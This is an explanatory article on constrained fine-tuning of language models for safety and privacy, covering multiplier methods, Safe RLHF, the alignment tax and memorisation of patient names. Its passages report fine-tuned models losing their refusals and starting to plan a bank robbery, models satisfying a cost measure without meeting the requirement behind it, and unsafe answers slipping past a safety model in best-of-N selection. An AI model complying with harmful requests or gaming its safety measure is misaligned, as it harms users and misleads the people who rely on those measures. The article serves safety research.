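# Constrained Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Safety and Privacy, and How the Constraint Interferes with the Main Objective

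## What constrained fine-tuning is, and what can conflict

Constrained fine-tuning trains a language model further towards one goal while keeping a second quantity within a numerical limit. For example, the goal might be better answers to medical questions, and the limit might be that the model complies with no more than 2% of harmful requests. The goal and the limit can conflict because both behaviours depend on the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the model.

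A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets the model's weights using a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training from those weights on a smaller, chosen dataset, which makes answers like those in the new data more likely and others less likely. Ordinary fine-tuning includes nothing that limits these changes to the behaviour the developer has in mind.

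### The main ways to fine-tune

Nearly every method uses gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at the task, and computes its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size.

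Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. It minimizes the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x, so the model learns to imitate the answers.

Reinforcement learning from a reward model starts from comparisons instead. People choose between pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective as

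maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts. KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

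Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b to the same prompt, its loss is

−log σ( β log[π(a) / π₀(a)] − β log[π(b) / π₀(b)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

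Any of these losses can be used to train all the weights or only a small addition to them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Training few parameters can still change a model's behaviour greatly, as the results on refusal below show.

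### A threshold or a weight

Let f be the main loss and g the second one, for example expected harm. The constrained problem is

minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε

and a model that meets the condition is feasible. Most developers solve a different problem in its place, a weighted sum with a fixed coefficient c:

minimise f(θ) + c · g(θ)

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) distinguishes between what developers want a model to do as well as possible and what must hold when people use it. In its safety example, the main loss is the KL divergence from a helpful but unsafe model. One constraint sets a minimum probability of refusal on unsafe prompts, and another sets a maximum on safe prompts to prevent over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

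The threshold ε is in the same units as the requirement, so a developer can take it from a policy, and an auditor can later check whether the model meets it. The coefficient c, by contrast, sets the weight of one loss relative to another, and the two losses may have no common unit. A developer can find out what level of harm a given c leads to only by training a model and measuring it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how difficult that search can be. They trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The coefficient that came closest met the requirement but gave only 74% accuracy, while a model trained to meet the 70% minimum exactly reached 84%. They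 concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable coefficient, but on a large model every attempt requires a full training run. The search also becomes harder with more requirements. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a weighted sum of three losses would have needed two hand-tuned coefficients for each intervention on the model at each strength.

On accountability, Ramirez and colleagues add that lowering c relaxes the requirement just as surely as raising ε does, but less openly, because it can pass for routine tuning.

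A constraint is not always the right choice. When the second quantity is a preference with no natural cut-off, a weight describes it better, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. The constrained problem is also harder to solve. The common approach replaces c with a multiplier that rises while the model violates the limit and falls while the model satisfies it. Safe RLHF applies this to harm in chat models. With a neural network, this procedure is not guaranteed to end at a model that satisfies the limit. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new prompts, though the same is true of a penalty.

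Researchers in this field use terms loosely, so it helps to check which problem a paper solves. For example, they often call the reinforcement-learning objective above "KL-constrained", but it penalizes divergence with a fixed weight, β, and sets no limit on how large the divergence can be.

### Three situations with different things to protect

Papers on a "safety–utility trade-off" may be about quite different problems, depending on what the model could already do and what the developer risks losing.

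Suppose a company wants to offer pupils a model that is good at school mathematics, and first adds safety by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Safety is the primary objective, and the constraint is that the model stays as good at mathematics as it was. The loss of general ability is called the alignment tax, or the safety tax when safety training causes it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the score on general tests before safety training minus the score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a similar definition for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Under that definition, there is no tax if reasoning performance stays level or improves. Whether safety training reduces general ability therefore has to be measured each time.

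When a company fine-tunes a chat model on its own customer-service replies, the model must learn the new task and still refuse harmful requests as it did before. In the typical set-up, described in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the training loss is an average over a dataset with no harmful content and no examples of refusal, so a model can reach a low loss whether or not it still refuses.

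*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that ordinary instruction datasets could weaken safety even when the user meant no harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect persists in newer models. Of 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models, 84 raised the harmful score (the share of harmful requests that a judge model marked as answered) by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after 200 LoRA steps on any of three general instruction datasets, but stayed at 1.4% or below after the same amount of training on school maths problems or medical exam questions. When asked how to rob a bank, the version trained on Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets, began to lay out a plan, while the version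 trained on maths problems still refused. In OLMo-2-13B, another of the eight models, however, maths data raised the harmful score by 23 to 35 points.

The remaining situation is learning from sensitive data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on old discharge reports so that it can draft follow-up plans, and the constraint is that nobody can extract a patient's name from it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied almost this case with 26,306 German clinical reports. Names appeared only in the inputs, never in the plans the model had to write. The researchers prompted the model with the text just before a name, plus the name's first character. With Llama 3.2 1B, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it, although the number of distinct names stayed at 15. With the larger Llama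 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. A model that has never seen the records can evidently guess some names, so a raw count of leaks overstates what the model memorized during fine-tuning, and a comparison with the model before fine-tuning is more informative.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiring files, student essays and support tickets raise the same problem. In each case, the training data for the task itself contain the sensitive material. When a shop adapts a chat model, by contrast, the data are innocuous and the damage is to behaviour they don't cover. A remedy for one case may not help in another. Mixing in general text may protect a model's mathematical ability, for example, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the model from memorising a name.

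One model can go through more than one of these situations. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied a two-stage pipeline for reasoning models. The first stage, reasoning training, improved the models' reasoning but made them less safe. Safety training then restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early case. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning from a reward model. The aim was broader than safety. OpenAI wanted a model that did what users asked, and in training it put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm. The training succeeded by that measure, as human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

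Reinforcement learning alone, however, made the model worse at several standard language tests. The team called this an alignment tax, and worried that such a tax would give people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. Their remedy was to mix pretraining back in. Alongside each reinforcement-learning update, they made an update that raised the probability of text from the original pretraining data, with a coefficient γ on that extra term. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

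| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

Raters liked the answers about as much with pretraining text mixed in as without it. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with the KL coefficient at 100 times its default value, the drops in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. Keeping the model's answers close to the reference model's evidently preserved its reading and translation skills less well than training on pretraining text did.

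InstructGPT's objective was still a weighted sum. The team chose γ = 27.8 after a sweep in which they monitored two of the tests, but that value does not show what level of reading comprehension the model had to keep.

### The trade-off curve

We can plot every model that a developer could produce from one starting point with a given budget, with general ability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. The upper-right edge of these points is the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front. A model is on this curve if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

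If a model on the curve scores 70 on a maths test and refuses 90% of harmful requests, it can only score higher by refusing fewer of those requests, which is a real trade-off. A model that scores 62 with the same refusal rate lies inside the curve. Its score is eight points lower with no gain in safety, so the loss is avoidable interference.

InstructGPT without pretraining data lay inside the curve, if we measure human preference instead of safety. Mixing in pretraining data recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 in the table, and most of it on DROP and translation, with almost no drop in preference. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the remaining shortfall was a real trade-off or a limit of the 2022 recipe. Mixing also doubled training time, so the comparison holds only for a developer who can train for twice as long.

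The memorisation experiments of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show both kinds of damage. When they kept training past the point of lowest loss on unseen data, the model went on memorising sensitive details while its predictions on new records got no better. Stopping earlier removes much of this interference. They also trained models to state a job applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the applicant's file. A model can learn that task only by memorising the secret, so no training method can teach the task and prevent the memorisation.

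On this plot, choosing a threshold means drawing a horizontal line at the required level of safety and finding the model furthest to the right on or above it. Using a weighted sum means moving a sloped line in from the upper right until it touches the cloud of models, with c setting the slope. Changing c can reach every point where the curve bulges outwards, but it can't reach the bottom of a dent, because the line touches the sides of the dent first.

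Ramirez and colleagues give a simple example: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the solution has sin x = 0.5 and cos x ≈ 0.87. Minimising cos x plus a coefficient times sin x doesn't find this solution. Any coefficient below 1 gives sin x = 1, which breaks the limit, and any coefficient above 1 gives sin x = 0, which over-satisfies the limit and leaves cos x at 1. It is hard to know whether the trade-off curves for real language models have such dents without tracing them.

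The plot also shows why the alignment taxes of two methods are comparable only when both models reach the same level of safety. A method that loses two points of capability may have added much less safety than one that loses five. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target.

In practice, researchers see only the part of the curve that their own methods reach. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plotted the intended change in a model's values against the side effects on its other values, for six checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning and six from DPO. The best checkpoints from each method traced a separate curve. A single better model proves that damage was avoidable, but showing that some loss is unavoidable requires ruling out methods that nobody has tried yet. Outside special cases like the random number,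 "on the curve" therefore means on the best curve found so far.

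## Stating the requirement as a constraint

Before training starts, a developer has to turn a requirement such as "the model refuses harmful requests" into a number and a limit on that number. Two developers can start with the same requirement and set limits that very different models could satisfy.

### What to measure

The refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model declines, is easy to explain and audit, but gradient descent can't use it directly. Each prompt counts as either refused or not, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the rate unchanged. Developers therefore train on a smoother quantity that should move with the refusal rate.

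One such quantity is the probability of a standard refusal, which Hounie and colleagues express as an average log-probability per token. Another is the loss on safe answers. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, take prompts with known safe answers and measure how much probability each answer loses during fine-tuning:

d = log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)

Here y is the safe answer to prompt x, π₀ is the reference model and π is the fine-tuned one. A d of 0.1 means the safe answer has become about 10% less likely, and a d of 1.8 means it is about one-sixth as likely as before.

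A developer can also train a cost model, which scores answers for harm much as a reward model scores them for quality. In Safe RLHF and its successors, a positive score means the answer is unsafe. A cost model can score whatever the language model writes, whereas the other two measures apply only to fixed texts.

Because d compares the model with its own starting point, it distinguishes safe answers that fine-tuning made less likely from those that were unlikely all along. But a relative limit also lets the model keep the reference model's faults. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, a judge model flagged 79% of the answers that a safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave to harmful prompts before task fine-tuning began. A fine-tuned model could stay at that level and still meet the limit.

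The choice of prompts also affects which harms the constraint covers. Hounie and colleagues drew their unsafe prompts from three categories of a public dataset: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. A limit on those prompts doesn't directly cover self-harm, for example.

Choosing a log-probability threshold takes much the same trial and error as choosing a coefficient. A developer can take a maximum harmful score directly from a policy, but no policy specifies a log-probability. When Hounie and colleagues raised the minimum average log-probability required of refusals from −0.32 to −0.24 per token, the share of unsafe prompts refused rose from 40% to 100%.

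### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a developer measures d on 100 safety prompts after fine-tuning, and d is 0 for 95 of them and 1.8 for the other five. The mean is 0.09, which is within a limit of 0.1. Yet d is above 1.0 for 5% of the prompts, which means their safe answers are less than 37% as likely as before. The table applies four kinds of limit to this model.

| Limit | Condition | Result in the example |
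|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of d is at most 0.1 | Passes, at 0.09 |
| Per prompt, with no offsetting | The mean of max(d − 0.1, 0) is zero | Fails, at 0.085 |
| Every training sample (pointwise) | d is at most 0.1 for each sample separately | Fails on five samples |
| Chance constraint | At most a chosen share of prompts has d above 1.0 | Passes if the share is 5%, fails if it is 1% |

A mean of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are zero, so the per-prompt and pointwise limits accept the same models when they cover the same examples. In practice, developers enforce them differently. The per-prompt version puts one shared penalty on answers that the model writes during training, while the pointwise version gives each sample in a fixed dataset its own multiplier.

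A limit on the average does restrict the worst cases a little. If d is never negative, a mean of at most 0.1 guarantees that no more than 10% of prompts exceed 1.0. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that it guarantees almost nothing beyond this. To rule out even one such prompt in 100, the developer would need a mean limit of 0.01, which would reject a model whose d was a trivial 0.02 on every prompt. The 10% guarantee no longer holds if some safe answers have become more likely, because their d is negative.

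The average of a yes-or-no measure is a rate, so an average limit and a chance constraint on it are equivalent. They differ only for graded scores.

Some researchers instead control the average of the worst cases, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, the CVaR for the worst 5% is 1.8. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model for many of these percentages, so a user can choose the degree of caution at run time. Other work changes the strength of the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires statistical confidence that the limit holds, and *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for safe answers with a probability approaching one.

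### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Safe RLHF, the best-known constrained method for chat models, limits the average cost across prompts, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, if a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, and the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

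This also happened in training. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Because the model already satisfied the constraint, further training under the average limit did little to make it safer. In another set of runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

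Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost c with max(c, 0) before averaging. In the two-prompt example, the average becomes 2.5 instead of −2.5, and only the unsafe answer contributes to it. Training then optimises safe answers only for helpfulness.

After this change, the usual theory of multipliers no longer applies. It requires some model to satisfy the limit with room to spare, and none can, because an average of max(c, 0) is never below zero. RePO instead uses a penalty weight that only rises, up to a cap.

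| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

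The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF met its limit of zero by a wide margin, yet the cost model classified 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO did better on safety and left the models slightly more helpful than they were at the start. Some of its lead may have other causes, because the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was an existing public model and the two Llama runs used different learning rates.

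Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalise only violations, but they average the costs first and apply a penalty only if the average exceeds the limit. For costs of −10 and +5, their penalty is zero, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. They chose this form because they expected that a limit on every answer would make training brittle by focusing it on the single worst violation. That objection applies less to RePO, which averages the violations.

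### A limit on every training sample

A developer who uses one multiplier for a whole dataset has to penalise easy and hard prompts equally. Hounie and colleagues give each sample its own multiplier, which adds only one number per sample.

Ordinary multipliers can fail however many there are. In the earlier example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, no fixed coefficient led to the solution. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the straight-line penalty with a curved one:

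s · max(0, v + λ/2s)²

Here v is the amount by which a sample exceeds its limit (negative if it is within the limit), λ is the sample's multiplier, and s sets the curvature. In the cosine problem, s = 3 and λ = 0.58 put the lowest point at sin x = 0.5, the correct solution.

They tested the method on three tasks, all with small models. In the first, a model had to decide whether to call a software tool, ask a follow-up question, say that no suitable tool was available, or answer directly. Under an average limit, Llama-3.2-1B scored 87 out of 100 at recognising requests it couldn't fulfil but only 60 at knowing when to ask a follow-up question. Under pointwise limits, it scored 79 and 77 respectively. The average limit had let good results in one category make up for poor ones in another.

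The second task was to rank search results so that short passages came first, provided that the correct passage still outscored each wrong one by a set margin. Tightening the average limit did not help the worst 5% of samples. Their constraint value averaged +112 at the loosest setting and +145 at the strictest, where the average over all samples was −155, far on the safe side of zero. On a ranking score that equals 1 when the correct passage always comes first, models under average limits reached at most 0.64, compared with 0.74 under pointwise limits.

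The third task was refusal, using a Llama-7B model that initially refused nothing. Both kinds of limit could bring refusals of unsafe prompts to about 100%, but the pointwise limit had a modestly lower alignment tax. On ordinary instructions, the pointwise model won 45.0% of helpfulness comparisons with the starting model and the average-limit model won 41.2%, where 50% would mean no loss. The pointwise results were also more consistent, with a cost model rating 96% ± 2 points of answers harmless, compared with 78% ± 30 points under the average limit.

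### Making a chance constraint trainable

Counting the prompts above a threshold has the same drawback as the refusal rate. If d falls from 1.8 to 1.7 on one prompt, the count stays the same, so it provides no gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a quantity that is never smaller than it. For a threshold τ and a slope k, each prompt contributes

max(1 + k(d − τ), 0)

This is never negative, and it is above 1 whenever d is above τ. If its average over all prompts is at most 0.05, then d exceeds τ on at most 5% of prompts.

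In the 100-prompt example, take τ = 1.0 and k = 1. Each undamaged prompt contributes 0 and each damaged one contributes 1.8, so the average is 0.09, while the true share of damaged prompts is 0.05. With a limit of 5%, the plain count passes but the smooth version fails, and training keeps pushing the five values down until they average 1.0. The smooth version is stricter than the count and also accounts for how bad each violation is.

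The choice of τ and k can change what the constraint means. Entesari and Fazlyab's main experiments, which enforce the limit by correcting each gradient step, use τ = 0.1, k = 10 and a 5% limit. With these values the expression simplifies to max(10d, 0), so the constraint requires the mean of max(d, 0) to be at most 0.005. This is again a limit on an average, but a strict one because improvements can't offset damage.

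With other values, such as k = 1 and τ = 0.1, the starting model itself breaks the 5% limit, because even a prompt with no damage contributes 0.9. The harmful score still stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every setting tested on one model and task, including this one. The 5% limit is better understood as a strictness setting than as the expected failure rate.

### Impossible limits, bad labels and misleading measures

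Sometimes no model can satisfy every limit. For example, if an annotator marks a harmless question as unsafe, the model may have to refuse it while answering an almost identical question elsewhere in the data. An average limit reduces the effect of such errors, but under pointwise limits, the multiplier on a sample whose limit can't be met keeps rising, which gives that sample more and more influence on training. To reduce this risk, Hounie and colleagues kept an unsafe example only if more than two annotators had labelled it and all of them agreed.

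They also developed a relaxed version, in which each sample's limit can loosen by an amount u for a penalty proportional to u². They preferred this to a chance constraint because a chance constraint counts violations without regard to their size. The optimisation loosens the limits that most hinder the main objective. These may belong to mislabelled prompts or to harmful requests that are hard to train the model to refuse. As the penalty coefficient fell from 20 to 10 to 5, refusals of unsafe prompts dropped to 73%, 49% and 21%, while the win rate recovered from 46.8% to 49.9%. A developer who relaxes safety limits this way needs to check which prompts had their limits loosened.

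A model can also satisfy the measure without satisfying the requirement behind it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety in systems that predict the results of actions, distinguishes between a hazard missing from the constraint and one that the constraint includes but the system underestimates. Better scoring can correct an underestimate, but it can't add a hazard the developer left out.

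Cost models mislabel some safe answers as unsafe and some unsafe answers as safe. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model raised its unsafe score for words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", even in refusals. It gave an unsafe score of 0.70 to an answer that declined to help someone obtain sensitive government data. They trace another error to training on pairs of answers. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe answer that is slightly riskier than other safe answers can then exceed the cost limit.

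In the RePO results, the cost model that supplied the training signal rated 96% of the Alpaca model's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 72% safe. The two judges scored answers to largely different prompts, so the gap doesn't directly measure the cost model's error, but it is a reason not to rely only on the measure used in training.

Even an accurate measure may improve only on the training data. In one of Hounie and colleagues' unsuccessful experiments, pointwise limits changed the probabilities of unsafe answers on training prompts but barely changed them on test prompts. In another, the model ranked 5% more of the training pairs correctly but no more of the test pairs.

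Optimisation can make small errors in a safety model much more harmful. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that generates several answers, discards those that a safety model rejects and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of generated answers are unsafe, pass the safety model's check and earn a higher reward than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500.

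This system selects answers without changing any weights, but a similar failure is plausible in fine-tuning against a learned cost model, which also favours high-reward answers among those the cost model accepts. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the selection close to the original mix of accepted answers limits the amplification, but this doesn't remove the unsafe answers that the safety model has accepted.

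## Enforcing a constraint with an adaptive penalty

Once a developer sets a limit, training must find a model that meets it while giving up as little of the main objective as possible. Most methods use a multiplier, a penalty weight that adapts during training.

### The Lagrangian

The constrained problem is to minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε. Its Lagrangian joins the two parts with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

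L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ · (g(θ) − ε)

For any model, we can choose the λ that makes L as large as possible. If the model exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and L grows without bound as λ grows. If the model meets the limit, λ = 0 makes L as large as possible, and L equals f(θ). Minimising this largest value over θ is the same as solving the constrained problem, because every model that breaks the limit has an infinite value.

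Training can't try every λ for every model, so it alternates between two small updates:

θ ← θ − η · (∇f(θ) + λ∇g(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (g(θ) − ε))

The first update is ordinary gradient descent on a weighted sum, with the current λ as the weight. The second update needs only the measured value of g, so it takes very little computation. In two small experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, the constrained runs took about 5% and under 2% longer than runs with a fixed weight. Methods for unlearning and for steering a model at run time use the same two updates, with other quantities in place of g.

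The developer still has to choose the step size α, but α affects how fast training reaches the limit and doesn't change the limit itself. In the classification experiment where none of 20 fixed coefficients hit the 70% requirement, 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as α. The five smallest failed because the multiplier rose too slowly to take effect before training ended.

### An example with two answers

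Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. The unsafe answer has reward 2 and cost 1, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost 0. For a fixed λ, the model should maximise

E[r(y) − λ · C(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where C is the cost. If training could set each answer's probability freely, the best choice would be

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − λC(y)) / β) / Z

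where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the probability of the unsafe answer is σ(2 − λ), where σ is the logistic function.

Without a constraint, λ is zero and the unsafe answer has probability 0.88. Suppose the developer limits the average cost to 0.10, which here means the unsafe answer's probability can be at most 0.10. Solving σ(2 − λ) = 0.10 gives λ ≈ 4.20.

The multiplier update reaches this value without solving the equation. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the model adapts fully after each update. The probability is initially 0.78 over the limit, so λ becomes 0.78 and the probability falls to 0.77. The next update raises λ to 1.45 and lowers the probability to 0.63. The multiplier keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts until the probability reaches 0.10.

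A developer who fixed the weight at 4 would get a probability of 0.12, slightly over the limit. If a retrained reward model then scored the unsafe answer at 3 instead of 2, the same weight would allow a probability of 0.27. An adaptive multiplier would rise to 5.20 and bring the probability back to 0.10.

The multiplier also measures how much the main objective would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. When the multiplier is 4.20, loosening the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the main objective by about 0.04. A developer can compare multipliers to see which of several requirements lowers the main objective the most.

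### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to a chat model. They first collected separate labels for helpfulness and harm, because an annotator who gives one overall preference between two answers has to decide how much to penalize a helpful answer for being dangerous. Their annotators judged whether each answer was safe in all 14 categories of harm, which answer was more helpful, and which was more harmful. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for instance, a detailed answer can be rated both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single preference.

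A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. If answer a is more harmful than answer b, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a · C(a)) − log σ(s_b · C(b))

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. Rankings determine only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well. The safety labels fix the zero point, without which a limit of zero would mean nothing.

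Dai and colleagues first required the cost C to be at most 0 for every answer the model could give. They then limited only the average cost, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every answer is safe. Taken literally, the stricter version is impossible for a language model that gives every string of tokens some small probability. In the second and third rounds of training, they lowered the limit on the average from 0 to −3, which added a margin of safety.

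Their multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J

where J is a moving average of the cost minus the limit. This keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to respond. At λ = 0.01, a given violation changes the multiplier by a hundredth of the percentage that it would at λ = 1. They also divided the combined loss by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier would not mean large training steps.

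The team started with Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. In each of three rounds, they generated answers with the latest model, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the team's test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also compared answers from different models, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. The final model gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness. If the usual chess scale applies, people would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

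These results reflect three rounds of fresh labels and new attack prompts as well as the multiplier. A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 and below put too little emphasis on safety, and weights of 5 and above put too little on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 judged that these models still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

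In the two-answer example, however, a fixed weight of 4.20 does exactly as well as an adaptive one. None of the seven weights tested in the experiment was between 2 and 5, so a good value may lie in that range. The experiment is better evidence that seven training runs can miss the right weight than that none exists.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it is highest just as the model reaches the limit. The penalty then pushes the model well beyond what the constraint requires. The multiplier starts to fall, but it may fall too far before the model violates the constraint again, and the cycle repeats.

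A simple example with two numbers shows this. One player chooses x to maximise x · y, and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0, and the gradient updates with step size α are x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx. If both players move at once, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, the distance from the solution doubles about every 140 steps. If the players take turns, the distance stops growing, but (x, y) circles the solution without getting closer.

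The average of all the points along the way does approach the solution, and many proofs for multiplier methods cover only this average. But developers normally deploy the last model, and averaging the weights of all the earlier models generally doesn't produce a model with their average behaviour.

In chat models, the KL penalty damps these cycles, but not always enough to stop them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers, where the risky answer may have a probability of at most 0.3. The reference model already gives it a probability of 0.3 and is the best solution. With a KL weight of 0.05, the ordinary updates still kept oscillating.

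Their remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates the next step. The simplest form replaces the latest violation v with 2v − u, where u is the violation one step earlier. If the violation has just fallen from 0.30 to 0.20, the ordinary update raises the multiplier by 0.20α and the optimistic one by only 0.10α, so the multiplier's growth slows before the model reaches the limit. In the two-answer problem, a version that predicts both the model and the multiplier converged.

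Li and colleagues prove that if training could set every answer's probability directly, the error in the latest model and multiplier would shrink towards zero at a geometric rate. For a neural network, they prove only that training gets close to the solution, and how close depends on the error in each update. The proof also assumes that some model stays strictly within the limit.

They then trained Alpaca-7B with the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic run met the safety limit and earned a higher reward, while the ordinary run ended up less safe. But they chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The language model's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's was at least 12 times as large. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic method can work with badly chosen step sizes, but not how much it would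 improve a well-tuned run. They also applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier, whereas the theorem covers applying it to both the language model and the multiplier.

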